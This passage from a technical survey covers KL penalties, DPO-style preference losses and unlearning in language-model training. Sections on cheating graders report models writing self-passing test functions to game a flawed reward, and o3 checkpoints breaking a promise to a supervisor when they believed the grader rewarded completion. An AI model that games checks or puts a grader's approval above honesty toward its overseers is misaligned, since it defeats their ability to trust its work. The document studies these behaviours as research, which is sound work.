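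Mittal and colleagues also trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics for 500 steps without a penalty. On the MATH-500 test, the final Llama checkpoint scored 51.5%, the same as the early-stopped one, and the Qwen checkpoints scored 66.9% and 66.8%. Neither model showed the late decline that Gao and colleagues saw with learned rewards. When they added a KL term, Mittal and colleagues got better and more stable results with smaller values of β. The reference for that term was a sharpened version of the original model, which favours the most likely outputs more strongly, so the experiment tests the ordinary penalty only indirectly.

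### Stability in longer runs

Other teams found that the penalty helps later in training. *APO* (2025) compares training runs with and without it for a model that reasons about images. On the MathVista benchmark, the run without a penalty was ahead at most steps but eventually declined, while the penalised run kept improving. The penalised model also did better on general benchmarks throughout training. A short comparison on MathVista would therefore favour dropping the penalty, even if a longer one might favour keeping it.

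*Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning at the trillion-parameter scale, reports a larger effect. Its training system generates answers with one program and computes gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Without a KL penalty, this mismatch grew without limit, the policy's outputs lost their variety, and the reward crashed. With the penalty, the mismatch stayed small and the reward rose steadily.

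The penalty seems to have limited a numerical problem that developers can also fix directly, as *Ring-Zero* describes. Shah and colleagues also found that training without a penalty was unstable when a slightly outdated copy of the policy generated the answers. Both results suggest that the penalty is most useful for stability when the model that writes the answers differs from the one being trained.

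A penalty doesn't make every run stable, though. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics at learning rates from 6 × 10^−7 to 6 × 10^−6. Without a penalty, training collapsed at 3 × 10^−6 and above, and adding a penalty did not consistently prevent this.

The right choice may also vary within one project. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) got the highest reward on easy problems by combining a KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, but its final recipe uses the penalty in only one of two settings.

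### Forgetting

A policy can lose abilities it had before training, or solutions it learned earlier in the same run. A KL penalty affects these two problems differently.

*RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, argues that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning because it learns from the policy's own outputs, and so tends to find solutions close to the original model in KL divergence. On this view, the divergence measured on the new task predicts forgetting, so penalising that divergence should reduce forgetting.

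Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute this. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The first column of figures is the accuracy on each task just after training on it, averaged across the five tasks, and the second is the average accuracy after training on all five.

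| Method | Just after each task | After all five | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| CPO (Luo's method) | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning does cause forgetting, though GRPO caused only about half as much as supervised fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty fails to reduce forgetting, because it gave no consistent gain in final accuracy across their three model sizes. That conclusion is too strong for the 4-billion-parameter model, where the penalty reduced forgetting by 4.4 points and lowered accuracy just after training by only 0.7 points.

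Their theoretical objection is more convincing. The usual penalty measures divergence on prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting depends on how the policy answers prompts from earlier tasks. Let K be the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, over whole answers to an earlier task's prompts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward on that task can change by at most √(K/2). If K is 0.02 nats, for example, the loss is at most 10 percentage points. A penalty on the current task keeps K small only if the two tasks are similar.

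Luo and colleagues find the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks and penalise further changes to them, which avoids storing old data. CPO kept its loss to 2.4 points this way.

Shen and colleagues studied the second kind of loss, where the set of training problems never changes. They recorded the success rate on each test problem at regular checkpoints. For Qwen3-8B-Base trained on mathematics without a penalty, each problem's best success rate was on average 28.2 points above its starting rate. The policy had lost 17.5 of those points by the end of training, so accuracy rose by only 10.7 points, from 23.7% to 34.4%.

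A policy trained with GRPO can start failing problems it had solved, partly because GRPO stops reinforcing a solution when every sampled answer is correct. The group-normalised advantage is then zero, but updates from other problems can still damage the solution. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested problems that a policy had answered correctly in every sample. In 269 of 1,275 checks (21%), the new samples included both right and wrong answers.

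A KL penalty does act on such problems, but it pulls the policy towards the original model, which may never have solved them. The results of Shen and colleagues fit this. On mathematics, penalties with β = 0.001 and β = 0.01 both limited learning, yet the policies still forgot more than with *replay*, which keeps training the policy on its own earlier correct answers. Replay raised the 8-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%.

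Qin and colleagues used a remedy that takes less compute, putting mastered problems back into the training batches, where they made up about 2% of the prompts. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 60.3% to 64.1%. There is better evidence for both remedies than for a KL penalty as ways to preserve solutions learned during the run.

### Two correct answers

Another objection is that the penalty itself reduces variety. GX-Chen and colleagues argue in a 2026 conference paper that, when rewards are equal and β is small, the KL-penalised objective tends by design to favour a single kind of answer.

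Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, which both earn a reward of 1. The original model writes A 9% of the time, B 1% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The exponential tilt multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer, but A remains nine times as common as B.

With whole texts, the imbalance can be much larger. If B is 200 tokens long and each token is on average 0.05 nats less likely than in an equally long A, the original model writes B about 22,000 times less often. The optimal policy then almost never writes B, even though both solutions get the same reward. Making them equally common would require an extra reward for B of β times the log of the odds of A over B under the original model. In the 9-to-1 case with β = 0.1, this is 0.22 points.

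This is a fair criticism of the objective, but dropping the penalty doesn't necessarily help. With no penalty, every mixture of A and B that avoids wrong answers is optimal, so the training process determines which one the policy reaches. In a simple model of training, each answer has one adjustable score, the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. The gradient for each correct answer's score is proportional to how often the policy writes that answer, so A's lead over B grows.

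| Answers that are correct | A to B at the KL optimum | A to B without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 (β = 0.23) | 73 to 1 |
| 99% | 9 to 1 (β = 0.15) | 238 to 1 |

So the penalty can preserve the original model's variety but can't add to it. This fits Korbak and colleagues' view that the penalty protects against distribution collapse.

Shen's experiments, which measured *pass@64* (the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct), show the same pattern. Training without a penalty raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics but lowered its pass@64 from 77.3% to 68.8%. On coding, the stronger penalty preserved most of the original pass@64, but accuracy improved much less. Replay again gave a better balance between accuracy and pass@64. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base on coding, it kept pass@64 at 83.7%, compared with 84.8% before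 training and 70.3% after training without replay or a penalty.

### Cheating for a score of 1

An automatic check is only as good as its tests, and a pass obtained by cheating scores the same as an honest one.

On problems that the original model can solve, the exponential tilt offers some protection, because it leaves the odds between two equally rewarded outputs unchanged. If the original model passes honestly 10% of the time and cheats once in a million attempts, honest passes remain 100,000 times as common as cheats. On a problem the model can't solve, cheating is the only way to score. If the original model again cheats once in a million attempts, the optimal policy cheats 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05.

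Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested penalties using a deliberately flawed grader. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems and told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. The grader gave 3 points if the code passed the real tests, or if the model wrote its own run_tests() and this ran without an error. Code that compiled earned another 0.5, so the model could get full marks by writing an empty test function.

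All the GRPO runs in the table except the last used a system prompt (an instruction placed before every problem) that described the model as an expert Python programmer. The team then tested each model with that prompt, with no system prompt, with a generic "helpful assistant" prompt, and with a prompt that forbade reward hacking. They counted an answer as strict reward hacking only if it contained both a self-passing test function and a wrong solution.

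| Training | Average accuracy over the four prompts | Strict hacking, by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 44.0% | 41.8–54.7% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on answers written without a system prompt | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |
| GRPO with a prompt that permits hacking | 39.1% | 23.3–45.1% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated hacking but also most of the improvement in accuracy. The team's own method lets the policy change freely under the programmer prompt, but penalises its divergence from the original model when there is no system prompt. This kept the accuracy gain and almost eliminated hacking, even under the programmer prompt.

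Both penalties had a weight of 0.05. When Zhao and colleagues varied the weight of their own penalty from 0.01 to 1, strict hacking under the four prompts never exceeded 0.7%, but larger weights reduced accuracy. At the smallest weight, the model still hacked in 7.6% of answers to a prompt that explicitly invited it to.

The fall in hacking is too large to be noise. The accuracy figures are less certain because they come from three runs per method and a small test set. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 6.3 points for accuracy under a single prompt.

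It is also unclear how long the protection would last. On a problem the model can't solve, hacking earns 3 points more than an honest failure. With an ordinary penalty at β = 0.05, that difference would multiply the odds of hacking by e^60, so the *optimal* policy would still hack. The penalty more likely worked by keeping the policy from discovering the hack, which is the explanation Zhao and colleagues suggest for their own method. Each run had only 200 updates and about 51,000 sampled answers, and a longer run would give the policy more chances to find the hack.

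### Learning to please the grader

Training on pass/fail scores may also teach a model reward-seeking, which is broader than any particular cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

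This is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one then behave the same way. The team therefore made two copies of each model and fine-tuned them on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. A difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

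In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The models were checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
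| Late | 87% | 9% |

Whether the late checkpoint behaved honestly depended mostly on which behaviour it predicted would score well. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to favour the grader also rose on average during the run, while how it weighed other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other changed comparatively little.

The team then tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. On a neutral question of coding style, this version shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less thoroughly, shifted far less.

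Reward-seeking and reward hacking are different. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit, without thinking about rewards. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

Capping the score can't prevent this, because an honest model and one that aims to please the grader can both earn the maximum. It is still unknown whether a KL penalty would slow it. Højmark and colleagues can't separate the effect of a penalty from that of the reward, because the o3 checkpoints all come from one run.

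### When each choice makes sense

The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when the problems have a known final answer, the developer cares mainly about such problems, and there are other ways to keep training stable. Replaying saved correct answers, or at least revisiting mastered problems, then deals with forgetting during the run more directly than a penalty would.

A penalty is easier to justify when an outdated copy of the policy generates the answers, when the model has to keep its general abilities, or when the tests have loopholes. How well it guards against loopholes depends heavily on the size of β. Suppose the original model can't solve a problem but produces a cheat that earns a reward of 1 once in a million attempts. If β is below about 0.07, the optimal policy uses that cheat more than half the time. At 0.001 or 0.01, the values Shen and colleagues tried, a penalty can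 at best delay the discovery of such a cheat, so repairing the tests matters more.

Developers can also choose which prompts the penalty applies to. Luo's theory and Zhao's experiment both support measuring divergence on prompts where the model's behaviour should stay the same, instead of on the task it is supposed to learn. A small set of ordinary prompts from outside the training task would be an easy way to try this.

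## Training directly on preference pairs

Training directly on preference pairs needs no reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training. The loss already contains the KL penalty, so there is no separate term for it. Developers still choose β, but on most preference data it doesn't limit how far the policy moves, even though they may expect it to.

### From the exponential tilt to a loss

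The standard method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive from the exponential tilt in three steps.

1. The tilt is π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
2. Nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z cancels.
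3. Replace π* with the policy being trained. For a preferred output A and a rejected output B, the margin is

m = β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)),

and the loss is −log σ(m).

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Each training step raises log π(A) and lowers log π(B), both with weight βσ(−m), which starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the factor σ(−m). With it, DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

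### When β stops mattering

As with a reward model, the loss falls whenever the margin rises, and the margin has a finite optimum only if annotators disagree. The margin is β times the change in the log odds of A over B. If nine annotators in ten prefer A and β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies those odds by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, as the exponential tilt does.

If all ten raters prefer A to B, no finite margin between them minimises the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the optimal policy then gives B zero probability, whatever the value of β. A larger β only changes how quickly training approaches that policy.

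The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when people disagree about which response is better. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A 51% of the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the labels for each pair are always unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three possible outputs and one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top output at every β they tried.

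Ordinary RLHF has the same problem in theory, because its reward model minimises the same loss. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty can restrain the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by merging reward modelling and policy training into one stage.

Stopping early still helps, but the policy moves a long way before the loss is small. When the loss on a pair reaches 0.007, the margin is about 5. At β = 0.1, this means the log-odds of A over B have changed by about 50 nats, which is a factor of about 5 × 10^21 in the odds.

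### Where the probability goes

The margin depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so it can grow while both become rarer. Suppose the reference model writes A, the preferred answer, and B 10% of the time each, and training lowers A to 1% and B to 0.0001%. The odds of A over B have risen 10,000-fold, and at β = 0.1 the loss has halved, from 0.69 to 0.34. But the policy now writes A a tenth as often, and 99% of its outputs are neither A nor B.

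DPO computes its loss only on the recorded preference pairs. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would also sample other answers and penalise the ones that the reference model rarely writes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives an example in which a prompt has three possible outputs, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely, so a policy can minimise it by splitting its outputs evenly between them, or by nearly always writing the third and giving the first two the same small probability.

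Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred output's probability *likelihood displacement*. They produced it with very simple data, in which each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first trained each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

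| Model | Preferred, rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "No" variants, "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Sure" variants, "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

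The shift from "No" to "Yes" happened when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. It reverses the answer, whereas a shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless.

Razin and colleagues trace this to the way a language model scores tokens, by comparing its internal state with a vector for each token. In a simplified version, the internal state is a single number, and a token's score is that number multiplied by 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training has to raise the internal state. Raising it by 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, which widens the gap as intended but also raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

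The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They prevented this fall by measuring how similar the model's internal states were for the two answers in each pair and removing the most similar pairs before training.

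The preferred answers can become less likely even while the policy improves. Developers often train the reference model on these answers first, so the answers are roughly samples from it. The average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can't be positive. Almost any change to the policy therefore makes the preferred answers less likely on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports experiments in which quality at first improved as this average fell, then declined. Developers have to read samples from the policy to see what has replaced the preferred answers.

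### A finite target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap. Let h be the change in the log odds of A over B relative to the reference model, so that m = βh. The IPO loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

IPO's loss rises if the gap grows past a target of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. This target comes from replacing the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that an output beats a randomly drawn alternative. That probability can't exceed 1, so IPO is another way of bounding the reward.

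If annotators disagree about a pair, the squared loss averages their targets. The table compares the two methods at β = 0.1.

| Share preferring A | Odds of A over B multiplied by, with DPO | With IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 99% | 9 × 10^19 | 134 |
| 100% | infinity | 148 |

With IPO, β controls how far the policy moves from the reference model even when preferences are unanimous. If the reference model writes two answers equally often and everyone prefers A, the optimal policy writes A 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1.

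But IPO's target is relative to the reference model, which may strongly favour the wrong answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the policy can then reach zero loss and still rank the pair incorrectly. For example, suppose the reference model makes the wrong answer B 22,000 times as likely as the preferred answer A, a gap of 10 nats. IPO at β = 0.1 closes only 5 nats of that gap, so B remains 148 times as likely. Gaps this large are easy to find among long answers, because their log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens.

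IPO also doesn't control which outputs gain probability. Both answers in a pair can become less likely while the gap between them stays at its target, and Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement when they replaced DPO with IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution if the comparisons cover every output the reference model can produce, and show that it can have infinitely many otherwise. No real dataset covers every possible text.

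Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, raise a different objection, which applies to both losses. Suppose 90% of people prefer A and the reference model already writes A nine times as often as B. If the aim is to reflect human preferences in proportion, nothing needs to change. DPO at β = 1 would still raise the odds of A from 9:1 to 81:1, because its loss trains the model to shift towards A from wherever the reference model starts. Hu and colleagues prove that if any loss of this general form improves the model on prompts where the reference model was not ideal, it must make the model worse on some prompts where the reference model was. Their own losses explicitly penalise departures from the reference model, and they report higher win rates with these losses than with DPO-based methods.

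### How quality changes during training

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares DPO and IPO with SLiC, whose loss falls to zero once the margin reaches 1. It trains Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and uses GPT-4 to compare their summaries with those in the dataset.

All three methods showed over-optimisation, with win rates that rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At small β, most runs of the largest model reached their best win rate within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model, and its win rate fell almost immediately. With IPO, models stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, and the largest model's win rate fell little or not at all.

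SLiC performed much like DPO even though its loss stops rewarding increases in the margin once it reaches 1. At β = 0.1, that margin still allows a shift of 10 nats on every pair, and the loss does not constrain other outputs. A cap on the margin is therefore not enough regularisation if β is small.

For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. For IPO, ranking accuracy also had little relation to the win rate within each model size. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could therefore easily pick one saved well after the win rate peaked. It is safer to save several checkpoints during the first pass through the data and have a judge compare their outputs.

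Penalising length didn't eliminate over-optimisation either. It changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but over-optimisation may have become worse.

An uneven mix of comparisons can also lead these methods to favour the wrong output. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reports a small test in which a policy with one adjustable parameter chose among three outputs. When one pair had 50 comparisons and the other two had 5 each, DPO favoured the first output. When every pair had 10, it favoured the second, and the average true reward rose from 0.895 to 1.17. IPO also got the order wrong on the unbalanced data. This happens because the policy can't represent the exponential tilt exactly, so the most frequent comparisons determine which errors it makes. A large language model is far more flexible, but it also has to share its parameters across millions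 of possible comparisons.

### χ² preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change the penalty from which the loss is derived. They add a χ² divergence, which penalises large density ratios much more strongly than KL does. With ρ = π(y)/π_ref(y), the optimal policy then satisfies

r(y) = β(ρ + log ρ) + a constant,

where DPO has only β log ρ. Their method, χPO, puts this new implicit reward into the DPO loss and clips the margin to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible true reward.

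The extra ρ makes a large implicit reward much easier to reach. At β = 0.1, DPO must make an output e^50 times as likely as it is under the reference model to give it an implicit reward of 5, whereas χPO must make it only about 46 times as likely. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under χPO's regularisation at this β makes no output more than roughly 11 times as likely, compared with 22,000 times under KL alone.

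For very small ratios, log ρ dominates and χPO behaves like DPO, so the probability of the rejected output can still collapse. Clipping eventually stops the margin from growing, because a pair whose margin has reached 2R no longer changes the policy.

χPO also shifts the balance between the two outputs in a pair. DPO pushes log π(A) up and log π(B) down with equal weight. In χPO, the weights are proportional to 1 + ρ for each output. If A has become three times as likely as under the reference model and B a tenth as likely, the upward push is 3.6 times as strong as the downward one. This should discourage displacement in pairs where A has already gained, but the weights are nearly equal again if both outputs have become rare.

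The main argument for χPO is a theorem that limits how far its policy's true reward can fall short of any chosen policy's. With n preference pairs and a suitable β, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the chosen policy's average density ratio, measured on that policy's own outputs. C equals 1 for the reference model and is large for policies that favour outputs the data rarely contain. With enough data, χPO therefore can't do much worse than the reference model or any other policy that the data cover well. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, so it is useless when the data have gaps.

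The theorem assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the pairs come from the reference model, and that the network can represent the optimal policy. The constant grows like e^(2R). If true rewards range from 0 to 5, this factor is about 22,000, and the number of pairs needed grows with its square, which is about 500 million. Huang and colleagues regard this exponential growth as a general feature of the Bradley-Terry model. They also say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data. The theorem is a good reason to prefer χ² in principle, but a developer can't use it to work out how much preference data is enough.

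### Adding a likelihood term

A simpler remedy for displacement is to add ordinary supervised training on the preferred output:

loss = −log σ(m) − α log π(A).

The new term directly penalises any fall in the probability of A. It doesn't limit the margin, because the loss is still lowest when the policy always writes A and never writes B.

Huang and colleagues analyse a version that applies the extra term to samples from the reference model. The average of −log π over those samples equals KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant, so this version adds the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. This limits the margin, because the reference model sometimes produces B and the term penalises the policy for making B unlikely. But it does little to stop new outputs from becoming common. Earlier work proved good guarantees for this version under a convexity condition that language models don't meet, and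 Huang and colleagues show that the guarantees can fail without it.

Razin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. In their refusal test, removing pairs with similar answers worked better than adding a likelihood term.

### Newer margin methods

Methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly try to choose a suitable margin for each pair or dataset. Few of them give the margin an upper bound.

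In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) first trains a reward model to estimate how strongly people prefer one answer to the other, then gives close pairs more weight in the DPO loss and obvious pairs less. On Reddit summaries, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the strongest alternative by about 5% in net win rate at ordinary sampling settings. But multiplying a loss by a positive weight doesn't move its minimum, so a pair with a single label still has an infinite optimal margin. The weight also never drops below one half, even for the most obvious pairs, when the reward model scores the preferred answer higher.

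*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses annotators' ratings of how strong each preference is. For a preference of strength k, the main loss is −log σ((m − τk)/q), where m is the margin, τ sets the size of the required margin and q is a learned scale for each prompt. A stronger preference therefore requires a larger margin before the loss becomes small, and the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. A version that also divides each log-probability ratio by the answer's length beat DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of prompts. The judge was a Skywork reward model, and models in that family can give high scores to gibberish. However, the method also did better with GPT-4.1 as the judge, with a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo of 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO.

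*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bounded margin. It starts from SimPO, which drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. SimPO trains the model to score the preferred answer at least γ higher than the rejected one, and the results are sensitive to γ. On pairs with similar scores, Fan and colleagues got a win rate of 49.5% at γ = 1 and 3.2% at γ = 6.

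Their replacement is the ratio (a − b)/|a + b|, where a and b are the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1. The loss squares any shortfall from a target ξ and only weakly penalises pairs that exceed it. Developers choose ξ before training from the distribution of ratios. Fan and colleagues found that the preferred answer's score rose steadily during training, whereas with AlphaDPO, a SimPO variant, both answers' scores fell.

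The formula doesn't guarantee this. Averages of −1 and −3 give a ratio of 0.5, and so do averages of −2 and −6, although the preferred answer is much less likely in the second case. Without a reference model, the loss also doesn't keep the policy near its starting point.

Wrong labels are a further danger, because DPO pushes their margins towards infinity in the wrong direction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reduces or reverses the weight of labels that the policy strongly contradicts. The method first divides the margins by their typical size, because margins grow as training sharpens the policy, and a fixed threshold would flag more and more labels as wrong. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the method's win rate stayed steady and exceeded that of DPO trained on clean labels.

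One label per pair limits what such a correction can recover. If the true margin is 2.2, so that nine people in ten agree, even a method given this margin will be wrong 10% of the time about whether the label was flipped.

### Unlearning, where the loss has no floor

Sometimes a developer wants a model to forget something, such as a person's private details or a copyrighted passage. The oldest approach for language models is *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training by minimising log π(passage).

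*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into a part that raises the probability of the preferred output and a part that lowers that of the rejected one. Gradient ascent uses only the second part, with its weight fixed at 1. DPO's loss can't fall below zero and its slope shrinks as the margin grows, whereas the gradient-ascent loss has no lower limit and a constant slope with respect to log π. A model that starts with a probability of e^(−100) for a passage already has almost no chance of reciting it unprompted, but each further nat of reduction in log π still lowers the loss by the same amount. Because the passage shares its parameters with everything else the model has learned, continuing this training for long enough damages unrelated abilities.

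*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) restores the shrinking weight. It treats the passage as a rejected output with no preferred partner, which means dropping A from the DPO loss. With ρ = π(passage)/π_ref(passage), the loss is

(2/β) log(1 + ρ^β).

The gradient of the negative preference optimisation (NPO) loss is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β), where ρ is the passage's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. This weight is 1 at the start of training and approaches zero as the model assigns the passage a lower probability. At β = 0.1, the weight is 0.54 once the passage's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats and 0.013 once it has fallen by 50.

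To see the effect, suppose each full-weight step lowers the passage's log-probability by 1 nat. The table shows the total fall.

| Steps | Gradient ascent (nats) | NPO, β = 0.1 (nats) | NPO, β = 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 | 9.9 |

Under NPO, the fall in log-probability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each tenfold increase in steps eventually adds about 2.3/β nats to the fall, so β again controls how far the policy moves in a run of realistic length. As β approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent. For any positive β, the loss still has no minimum, so NPO slows the divergence but doesn't stop it.

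If a reward is bounded, a policy that reaches the maximum cannot gain more reward from further training. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, study unlearning by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In the existing method they build on, an answer earns 1 if it contains none of a list of forbidden terms and 0 otherwise, so a policy that always avoids the terms already has the maximum reward. They trained Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, to forget 20 targets, such as the author Stephen King. Its score on fill-in-the-blank questions about the targets fell from 0.66 to 0.37, while its general ability hardly changed.

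The score on related facts that the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 0.60 to 0.46, so a bounded reward doesn't confine the forgetting to the target. Zaradoukas and colleagues also tried a reward that decays exponentially with the number of forbidden terms. It stays between 0 and 1 but gives partial credit, and it produced similar forgetting in as little as a third of the time. Both rewards depend only on listed words, so a model can get the maximum reward by avoiding a name while retaining the facts associated with it.

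## Image generators: diffusion and flow models

The KL penalty and DPO both compare two models' probabilities for the same output. For most image generators, calculating those probabilities takes a lot of compute, so developers have to penalise something else.

Diffusion and flow models turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. Developers train a flow model on real pictures blended with noise, in proportions from t = 0 (all picture) to t = 1 (all noise). A network learns to predict the *velocity*, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate a picture, the sampler starts with pure noise and repeatedly moves a short way against the predicted velocity. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the open model in most of the experiments below, takes 40 steps by default. Diffusion models work similarly, but their networks usually predict the noise, and their samplers often add a little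 fresh noise at each step.

Many different sequences of noisy intermediate pictures can end in the same picture, so its probability is an integral over all of them, rather than a simple product like the probability of a language model's answer.

### Penalising the denoising path

The probability of a whole sequence, or *path*, is easy to compute if every step includes random noise, because each step then draws the next picture from a normal distribution whose mean the network determines. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) proves that the KL divergence between two models' final images is at most the sum of the divergences at each step, and penalises this sum.

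If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation s and their centres are a distance d apart, their KL divergence is d²/(2s²). The penalty is therefore a weighted sum of squared differences between the two networks' predictions, and can be computed without a noisy estimator such as K1 or K3. But to save compute, Fan and colleagues leave out the part of the gradient that accounts for how an early step affects later divergence. Token-level penalties in language models omit the same part.

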